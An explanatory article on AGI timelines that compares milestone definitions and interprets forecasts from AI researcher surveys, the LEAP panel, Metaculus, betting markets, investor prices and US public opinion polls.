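# AGI timelines: why experts, the public and investors expect different things

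## What exactly is being forecast when people give a date for AGI?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. A forecast of when it will arrive is called a timeline. A fuller timeline is a probability distribution, which gives the chance that AGI will arrive by 2030, by 2040, and so on. Researchers, professional forecasters and company heads have published timelines, and investors reveal something loosely similar through the prices they pay for shares and bonds.

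As of December 2026, the dates people give for AGI are decades apart. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to take over AI research soon. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. In the spring, a large panel of AI experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Bond prices show no clear sign that investors expect either.

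That gap comes partly from disagreement about the world and partly from differences between the questions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement to differing definitions. They add that people who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Telling the two kinds of disagreement apart requires knowing what event each date refers to.

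### The milestones, from narrow to broad

The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the word AGI and forecasts a series of narrower events. The narrowest is the **automated coder**, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Because this depends only on what the company would prefer, the milestone can arrive without anyone losing a job. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) gives a more exact test. An AI qualifies if, with 5% of the company's computing power and no human coders, the work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

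Besides writing code, AI research requires choosing which experiments to run and working out what the results mean, a skill the group calls research taste. A **superhuman AI researcher** can code and also has research taste. AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. The name is slightly too strong, because the AI only has to match a staff in which every researcher is as good as the company's best one.

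Both of these milestones concern what happens inside an AI company. **Top-expert-dominating AI** is a much broader milestone, requiring AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The AI Futures Project takes this to mean that the system, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, because there may not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half the country's AI computing power.

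The 2050 date is for yet another target. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This requires less skill than top-expert-dominating AI, since one professional in ten can still be better than the system, but it may require more breadth, because falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay the date. The panellists also forecast the year in which more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, which could be later than the year it first exists.

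Two older milestones come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. **High-level machine intelligence**, or HLMI, exists when unaided machines can do every task, including plumbing and surgery, better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". **Full automation of labour**, or FAOL, is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

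HLMI and FAOL look like nearly the same event because occupations are just bundles of tasks, as the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours remarks in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Yet the researchers' combined forecast put HLMI at 2047 and FAOL at 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues at RAND say FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a later date. But AI Impacts' wording, that machines "could be built" for any occupation, doesn't require deployment. Perhaps many respondents read the question the way Sarma and colleagues did.

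**Transformative AI** is the broadest of these terms. It is defined by effects rather than abilities, as AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some forecasters set a numerical threshold, such as a year in which inflation-adjusted world output exceeds 115% of its previous peak. An effect of that size depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions after its invention. So the milestones need not arrive in order from narrow to broad. AI well short of HLMI might transform the economy, or HLMI might exist for years before output changed much.

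Forecasters also use other targets. The forecasting website Metaculus has an AGI question with four conditions, which 80,000 Hours considers both too strict, because an AI must have general robotic abilities to pass, and too loose, because an AI that passed might still be unable to do most remote jobs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), adds the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. Someone deciding on safety policy may care far more about that date than about when AI can do office work.

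Different definitions explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050, since an AI company's research is much narrower than all the office work in an economy. But Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028, while the LEAP experts, whose definition requires less skill, put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only 25%, even assuming it arrives this century. Cost limits and slow agreement among panellists could account for a few years of that difference, as could new evidence from the months between the two forecasts, but together these can hardly explain all of it.

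### One accountant, several answers

Suppose an AI can prepare accounts and tax returns, spot errors and answer clients' questions better than nine in ten accountants. But running it costs three times as much as paying an accountant, and it cannot walk round a warehouse to check that the stock in the books is on the shelves.

For this one occupation, the AI meets LEAP's standard for AGI. It beats the 90th percentile, it costs three times as much as a human, which is under the limit of five times, and the stock check does not count because it is physical. The AI does not meet the standard for HLMI, because it costs more than a human and cannot do the stock check in the warehouse. It also falls short of top-expert-dominating AI if the best tax specialists still do better work.

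If the price then fell by 90% and a robot could count stock, accountancy would meet the standards of HLMI and FAOL, though neither milestone would be reached until every other kind of work met them too. The accountant may still have the same job, because regulators require a human signature or because the partners haven't changed how the firm works. That wouldn't matter for HLMI, but it would for transformative AI, because neither output nor employment would have changed. The automated coder could have arrived long before any of this, since an AI can be excellent at writing software and still be very bad at sorting out a client's receipts.

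A measure called the **time horizon** appears in many timelines, and people easily mistake it for a milestone of this kind. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, calculates it by timing people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fitting a curve to the AI's success rate at each length. In May 2026, METR put the 80% time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

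The figure describes how difficult a task the AI can manage, not how long it can work unattended, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An AI with an eight-hour time horizon would not necessarily be able to do the accountant's working day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons that apply here. The people the AI is compared with are closer to a new hire than to someone who has known the client for ten years, and the test tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most office work lacks. Time horizons also vary by field. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software.

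### How to read a timeline

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each gave three dates for the automated coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their November revision has since replaced these dates, but the August set is still a good example of how a timeline works.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
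| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. Lifland's median of January 2030 is not a prediction that the automated coder will arrive in that month, or even in that year. The 10th percentile is the date by which Lifland saw a 10% chance of arrival. The 90th is the date by which Lifland saw a 90% chance, which leaves a 10% chance that it arrives later or never.

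Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are only 26 months apart, but their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Still, all three forecasters saw at least a one-in-ten chance by the middle of 2027, so anyone preparing for an early arrival could treat the three forecasts as almost the same. Forecasts like these are typically lopsided because an event that might be three years off can come at most three years early but many decades late.

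A group's median, such as LEAP's 2050, is the middle answer among the experts and does not show how unsure any one of them is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's questions, each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each made up roughly half of the total variation. A chart showing only each expert's best guess would therefore leave out about half of the panel's uncertainty.

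AI Impacts combined its answers differently. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047. This method reflects minority views. If one of ten forecasters is certain the milestone will come in 2028 and the other nine are certain it won't come before 2060, the averaged curve shows a 10% chance by 2028, although the typical forecaster puts it at zero.

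Headlines tend to drop the conditions attached to a forecast. LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% implied by a median gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This arithmetic is rough because the figures are medians from a panel, not one person's beliefs. Quoting "2050" alone makes the panel's forecast seem several years earlier than it was.

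The 2027 forecast instead assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance that companies or governments slow development enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 45%, so that person's median date moves past 2027 even though their view of the technology hasn't changed. The condition matters more than usual here because Lifland and colleagues are calling for a slowdown. If they get one and no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, that will not show that their forecast was wrong.

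### What investors' prices measure

Investors rarely publish a date for AGI, so researchers have to infer their expectations from prices, which depend on discounting. Money that arrives later is worth less today because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. At a return of 5% a year, £100 due in ten years is worth about £61 now, and £100 due in thirty years about £23. A share price is, in principle, today's value of all the profits that shareholders expect the company to earn for them, with the most distant profits discounted most. The real interest rate is the return on lending after inflation, and it can be measured from government bonds whose payments rise with prices. It is roughly the minimum rate at which investors discount everything else. If the discount rate rose from 5% to 8%, the £100 due in ten years would be worth about £46 instead of £61. A belief in early AGI could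 therefore push a share price up through larger expected profits and down through heavier discounting. It is also hard to tell from a price what investors mean by AGI, or whether they expect it at all. An investor who pays more for a chipmaker's shares may be betting on AGI or only on two more good years of chip sales.

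## What dates do AI researchers and professional forecasters give?

People who run surveys can define the event and ask when it will happen, which avoids the trouble with prices. AI researchers and forecasters mostly give 50% dates between the early 2030s and 2050. But one group of researchers gave 2116, while others in the same survey gave 2047 in answer to a nearly identical question. The wording of a question therefore matters about as much as who answers it.

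### Published AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. It asks people who have published at leading AI venues when machines will reach HLMI (every task done better and more cheaply than by human workers) or FAOL (the same for every occupation). It surveyed researchers who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and expanded to six venues in 2023.

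| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put it at 2059, which a later analysis changed to 2060. The paper described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because HLMI had gone from 45 years away to 37, but six of those years had passed between the surveys. Over the same period, the FAOL date moved almost three decades later, even though GPT-3 and the first good image generators came out. It is hard to think of anything in those years that should have made full automation look further off. The change is probably noise, and it gives some idea of how noisy people's answers about the next century are.

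The change between 2022 and 2023 is harder to dismiss. The forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The 2023 survey also drew on six venues instead of two, which makes the two years somewhat harder to compare, but the extra venues seem unlikely to have caused such a large shift by themselves.

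A 50% date also doesn't show the wide range of years that the 2023 respondents considered possible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that, as a group, they saw a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037, if science continues undisrupted. They also gave at least even odds that AI could build a payment processing site or fine-tune a large language model by 2028, while their 50% date for HLMI was more than two decades away.

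Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, according to its *FAQ*. Sandkühler and colleagues looked for signs that this had skewed the sample and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody knows what dates the people who didn't reply would have given. People who expect AGI soon might be more willing than others to fill in a questionnaire about it. A more basic doubt, whatever the response rate, is whether the respondents can forecast well. A NeurIPS paper is much stronger evidence that someone can do AI research than that they can predict where the whole field will be in twenty years.

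AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and presented the answers in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the expected dates have moved closer again. The older 2047 figure comes from the 2023 survey, which people still quote and which Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treated as the most recent large one. Its respondents answered only seven months after GPT-4 came out, when AI agents could do very little useful work.

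### Two questions, 69 years apart

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL, so no individual had to hold both of the seemingly contradictory views. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs about AI, and nearly all of the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts must come from the questions themselves.

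One likely cause is that the FAOL question came after questions about particular jobs. Respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons and a few others, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. If this is right, the FAOL respondents had thought about the matter more concretely, and their answers aren't obviously worse. But they may have been picturing one hard-to-automate profession and its licensing rules instead of what machines could do.

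Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, argues that the two dates cannot both be meant seriously. That seems fair of the respondents as a group, but it leaves open which date to discount. Most people who quote the survey have in effect discounted the FAOL date by never mentioning it. AI Impacts acknowledged in its 2022 summary that its headline date "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers. In the 2023 survey, the HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047. The FAOL curve rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, and is at roughly 15% in 2047. If the two questions are equally good measures of the same belief, averaging them gives about a one-in-three chance by 2047, rather than one in two.

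The FAOL answers also look rather rough. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 years and a 90% chance within 200 years. Such round numbers suggest that respondents meant "a very long time" and had not calculated a date. Taking the median answer and combining fitted curves are both reasonable ways to summarise the replies, but the paper used the second for its headline figure, which put the 50% chance at about 120 years instead of 100.

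A second framing effect depends on whether respondents fill in years or probabilities. AI Impacts asked some people for the number of years until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. It gave others the years and asked for the chances. For example, the questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022), which the 2023 survey repeated almost word for word, asks how likely FAOL is within 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled view would describe the same curve either way, but in practice people who fill in chances tend to imply later dates. Perhaps asking "how many years until a 50% chance?" encourages people to assume that the milestone will happen, whereas asking about the next ten years encourages them to start from zero and add a little. Neither version is clearly right, and the published 2047 is an average over both.

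Respondents who give probabilities create another problem, because many of them never state a 50% date. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance within 20 years and a 30% chance within 50. To estimate the 50% date, an analyst has to fit a curve to those points and extend it. A log-normal curve reaches 50% at 94 years, and a Weibull curve, another standard choice, reaches it at 82. Both pass exactly through the two points, so the researcher's answers give no basis for choosing between them. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) sets out the judgements involved in fitting and combining such curves.

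This affects FAOL much more than HLMI. The people who gave probabilities for FAOL offered no opinion about the years after 2073, fifty years from October 2023. Their contribution to the 2116 date therefore comes entirely from the analysts' extension of the curve beyond those answers.

### Will current methods be enough?

A March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, included a survey that asked about the route to AGI, not the date (AAAI, 2025). In the survey, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

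According to a summary in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the survey's 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies. Just over half were in North America. The survey accompanied the work of a panel of 24 researchers who met between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel thought existing systems had basic shortcomings: they struggled to plan over long periods, could not keep learning after training, and lacked humanlike memory for past events.

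The survey question behind the 76% covered current AI approaches in general, though sceptics often cite the figure as a verdict on language models, and The Decoder's headline encourages this. The answer also doesn't imply a date. A researcher could agree with the 76% and still have a short timeline, if they think AGI needs one more idea on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that somebody will have that idea by 2030. Another could disagree with the 76% but have a long timeline, because they think current methods will reach AGI only with more computing power than anyone will build before 2060.

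The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed since the survey. While the panel was meeting, AI companies were just starting to train models at scale to reason through problems step by step. This could reasonably be called either a new method or the scaling up of an existing one, so respondents who agreed about everything that has happened since could still disagree about whether they had been right. The survey is good evidence that in early 2025 most academics did not believe scaling up existing methods would be enough, but it is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

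### What LEAP's experts expect

LEAP is more recent than any of these surveys. Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute gives its LEAP panel a new set of questions. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Because its membership stays largely the same, a change in the answers between two waves is more likely to mean that people changed their minds.

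In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this, assuming it happens. LEAP's definition of AGI compares the system with 90th-percentile professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard does not rise if accountants and lawyers get better at their jobs by using AI.

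The definition's cost limit, five times the price of human labour, rules out a system that can do the work only by using enormous amounts of computing power. The limit probably delays the date only a little, since the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has tended to fall fast.

Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

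To turn these into overall chances, each conditional figure has to be multiplied by 0.8:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the year when the right-hand column reaches 50%, which requires the middle column to reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065, in roughly 2057. An overall chance of 75% requires 93.75% in the middle column, which happens late in the century. The overall chance never exceeds 80%, so it never reaches 90%. The missing 20% covers the possibilities that AGI comes after 2100, that it never comes, or that it comes and the panellists can't agree that it has.

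The range from 2039 to 2065 understates the panel's overall uncertainty, because it reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty but not the disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues found that the two contribute equally across LEAP's questions as a whole. If that also holds for this question, the middle half of the panel's combined beliefs spans roughly 37 years, which is the typical expert's 26 years multiplied by about the square root of two.

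The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster put the same odds on 2028. So the experts expect about two decades to pass between that milestone and an AI that meets LEAP's definition of AGI. Much of the gap may come from the definition's requirement that AI succeed in every primarily non-physical occupation. The experts may also doubt that skill at well-specified software tasks carries over to other office work.

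Some of the nearer forecasts began to look slow almost immediately. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts had also done so, but somewhat less.

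The eighth wave also repeated a question from the first, nine months earlier, about how important AI will have become by 2040. Panellists answered on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases were modest, and participants moved in both directions, with 15% raising their answer by more than a point and 11% lowering it by as much.

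### The 23% that was not a probability

LEAP often asks panellists to predict what other panellists will say, which led to a mistake in its first report. The survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked experts what share of LEAP's panellists would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match. The average answer was 23%, which the report wrongly presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

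Two experts could both expect about 23% of the panel to call progress rapid, yet give rapid progress very different probabilities. The first is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. This expert's probability of rapid progress is zero. The second sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 9% to claim it if it doesn't. This expert's answer is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 9%, or about 23%. Readers therefore can't work out the probability of rapid progress from the published average without knowing how each expert expected the panel to vote under each outcome.

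The blogger titotal helped expose the error and later published a full breakdown of it. The Forecasting Research Institute openly corrected the report to match the wording of the survey question, and made the same change to its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Introducing LEAP*. The data were unaffected, but the original text presented an estimate of other people's opinions as a forecast about the world, and anyone who copied the 23% before the correction will have repeated the mistake.

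The AGI question in the eighth wave is safer, though it too depends on the panel's opinion. The answer is the probability of a definite event, a majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, which is not quite the probability that AGI exists. If panellists are slow to admit that a system has met the definition, they will agree on a later date than the date of arrival. They could also agree too early, if an impressive product persuades them before anyone has tested it on all the occupations. The institute presumably chose a vote because it gives a definite result and no official body will ever certify AGI.

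### Metaculus and betting markets

Metaculus instead uses a list of tests to decide whether AGI has arrived. Its main AGI question is when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also show expert knowledge in many fields, do well on difficult reasoning and programming problems, and assemble a model car from instructions. Anyone can register and forecast, and about 1,800 people have done so on this question.

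The Metaculus forecasters' combined date has moved more abruptly than any survey's. In mid-2022 it was mid-2057. A year later, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported it as October 2031. (The 2026 in that headline comes from an easier Metaculus question that doesn't involve a robot.) The forecasters had brought their date forward by about 26 years, while the AI Impacts respondents brought theirs for HLMI forward by 13 years over roughly the same period.

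The Metaculus date has barely changed since then. In early 2026 it was August 2032, according to a copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki, a reference site. That is ten months later than the estimate more than two and a half years earlier, despite rapid progress in language models. The forecasters may have overreacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023, and progress may have been catching up with their expectations since. Or the date may now depend on the model car task. If most forecasters think software will pass the written tests well before a robot can follow assembly instructions, further news about software gives them no reason to change their date. In that case the question has become a forecast about robotics, and its agreement with other AGI dates in the early 2030s is partly a coincidence.

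Sarma and colleagues group forecasting sites such as Metaculus with prediction markets, whose central estimates they place in the 2030s. Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, though. They compete for points and reputation, and may wait years to learn how accurate their AGI forecasts were.

Real-money markets on AGI cover a narrower question than when it will arrive. Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges where people trade on future events, have listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce by a given date that it has achieved AGI. These contracts are easy to settle because an announcement is easy to verify, but their prices reflect traders' guesses about what OpenAI will find it useful to say. The company could declare AGI early for publicity, or build something that meets every definition in use and avoid the word for legal or political reasons.

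Prices of long-dated contracts can also understate probabilities, because traders discount money they won't receive for years. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2035 if AGI has arrived by then. At a return of 5% a year, a certain dollar nine years from now is worth only about 64 cents today. A trader who is 70% sure of AGI by 2035 should therefore pay no more than about 45 cents, unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. Someone who read that price as a probability would wrongly conclude that the trader thinks AGI probably won't arrive by then.

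## What does the public expect, and why does it differ from experts?

Surveys give mixed evidence on whether the public has longer timelines than experts. LEAP surveys both experts and a sample of the American public, and on most of its questions the public expects slower progress. But when one pollster asked Americans when something very like AGI would arrive, about half gave dates far earlier than the median in any of the expert surveys.

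### What LEAP's public sample expects

The public's median forecast in spring 2026 was that AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Murphy and colleagues found a similar pattern in LEAP's first three waves, in 2025. The median member of the public expected that by 2030 AI would score 50% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and assist with 10% of American working hours. The median expert expected 75% and 18%. Still, the two groups' forecasts overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen expert is only 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public.

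The public also expects AI to matter less by 2040 than experts do. LEAP measures this with Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Each panellist gives a probability for each level, and the figures below are averages weighted by those probabilities. Someone certain of Level 8 therefore gets the same score as someone who gives Levels 7 and 9 a 50% chance each.

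| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In 2025, the superforecasters were about halfway between the public and the experts. Nine months later they had moved most of the way to the experts' position, while the public had hardly moved. The public's average is now closest to credit cards and the experts' is closest to electricity.

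LEAP's public sample consists largely of unusually engaged participants in earlier research. LEAP weights their answers to match the US population, but they still aren't entirely typical of the public. They probably follow the news more closely than most people, and it is hard to say which way that shifts their forecasts.

### A poll in which half expect AGI within two years

In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults about "expert-level AI". Under its fairly demanding definition, the AI had to pursue complex goals independently and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as doing original research from start to finish and carrying out business plans that last several years. The question was "When do you think the following will be developed?", and the options were "already exists", five ranges of years, "never" and "not sure" (Bryson Gillette,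 *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the poll's results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In the poll, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, presumably including those who chose "already exists". The same share expected superhuman AI, which far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, within five years.

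These answers are very hard to reconcile with LEAP's. An AI that could run a business for years could surely manage a day of programming. Yet half of Bryson Gillette's respondents expected the business-running AI by late 2027, while the typical member of LEAP's public doesn't expect the programming AI until 2037. The two samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

The way Bryson Gillette asked its questions may have led respondents to choose earlier dates. Its descriptions named large companies building these systems and told respondents that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, though few respondents seem to have believed this. Three of the five ranges of years also fell within the next decade, so someone with no firm view who picked a range near the middle would have chosen a fairly early date. LEAP instead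 asks panellists to name a year.

The public was giving early dates well before ChatGPT, though. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, reports a survey from that period in which Americans gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026. AI researchers' date at the time was 2061.

### The eight-hour test

The public's forecasts in LEAP also conflict with each other. Besides the date for eight-hour tasks, LEAP asked how long the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The public's median forecast was 3 hours, a doubling in a little over eight months. At that pace, growing from 3 hours to 8 would take about 1.4 more doublings, or another twelve months. The horizon would then reach eight hours around the end of 2027, nearly ten years before the public's median date.

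The table below shows the same test applied to all three groups. It also shows when each would reach eight hours if the time horizon grew by the same number of hours each month rather than exponentially.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours if doubling continues | Eight hours on a straight line | Group's own median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3.0 hours | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |
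| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |

The experts also fail the test, but by two or three years instead of nearly ten. The superforecasters are off by at most slightly more than a year. The test checks only whether each group's forecasts agree with each other, so a group could pass it and still be badly wrong about AI.

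The two answers could still be consistent. The figures are group medians, and the people near the middle on one question may not be near the middle on the other. A proper test would compare each person's two answers. It is also reasonable to expect growth to slow. Suppose someone sees a 45% chance that the doubling continues and a 55% chance that progress stalls for ten years from the end of 2026. Their median date would fall in the late 2030s, after the stall ends, even though they see a good chance of eight hours by the end of 2027.

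The typical respondent seems unlikely to have held that view, although it is coherent. To go from 3 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in mid-2037, the time horizon would have to double about once every seven years. The public would have to expect it to double in eight months and then, almost immediately, to grow about ten times more slowly.

### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

The most obvious explanation for the public's late date is **exponential growth bias**, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. Experiments provide good evidence for this bias. In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series of numbers that grew exponentially. Often two-thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them first did not help.

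In a poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. That fits the bias, although people's memories of what they used to expect aren't very reliable.

But the bias explains only a small part of the gap in the eight-hour example. Someone who ignored compounding and drew a straight line through the public's own forecast would reach eight hours in April 2029, only 16 months later than steady doubling implies. That leaves about eight years of the gap unexplained. The public's answer requires growth much slower than a straight line, so respondents must have expected a severe slowdown or answered the two questions without connecting them. Wagenaar and Sagaria's subjects were also extending a series of numbers in front of them, a much narrower task than forecasting a technology.

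### Would more contact with AI change people's minds?

Another possibility is that most people haven't seen what the best systems can do. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found that 42% of US adults had never used an AI chatbot. Among those who had, only 4% listed coding as one of their three main uses, or about 2% of all adults. Few members of the public therefore had much experience of AI doing software work, which is what LEAP's time-horizon questions are about.

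People who use AI a lot rate it more highly. In July 2026, YouGov asked Americans to compare AI with humans on questions that require factual knowledge, complex reasoning or creativity. Heavy users were more likely than people who rarely or never use AI to say that AI was better at each. This is only a correlation, so using AI may convince people that it is capable, or people who already think so may use it more.

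Wider use of chatbots hasn't obviously brought the public closer to the experts either. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. Yet LEAP's public respondents barely raised their estimate of AI's importance between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Perhaps asking a free chatbot for a recipe teaches people little about what the strongest coding agents can do. Researchers could test this by giving a randomly chosen group one of those agents for a month, then comparing the group's forecasts with everyone else's.

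### Do people know what the question means?

Vague definitions help to explain why other surveys get such early dates for AGI, though not the 2037 date, because LEAP's question about eight-hour tasks was precise. In 2023, the Sentience Institute, a research group, asked Americans when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would arrive, without defining any of them. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years each for the other two. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median for sentient AI was also five years. The median was therefore the same for an AI as capable as a person, an AI much more capable than any person, and an AI with feelings. It seems unlikely that many respondents had thought of these as separate events.

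About 19% of respondents thought AGI had already arrived, according to a summary of the survey by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services. The summary gives the same figure for human-level AI and superintelligence, so the number may be rough. A chatbot can hold a conversation about almost anything, and without a definition it is natural to call that general intelligence, so these respondents weren't necessarily confused. In the July 2026 poll, YouGov found that 33% of Americans believed AI could already think better than the average person, and another 25% thought the two were about equal.

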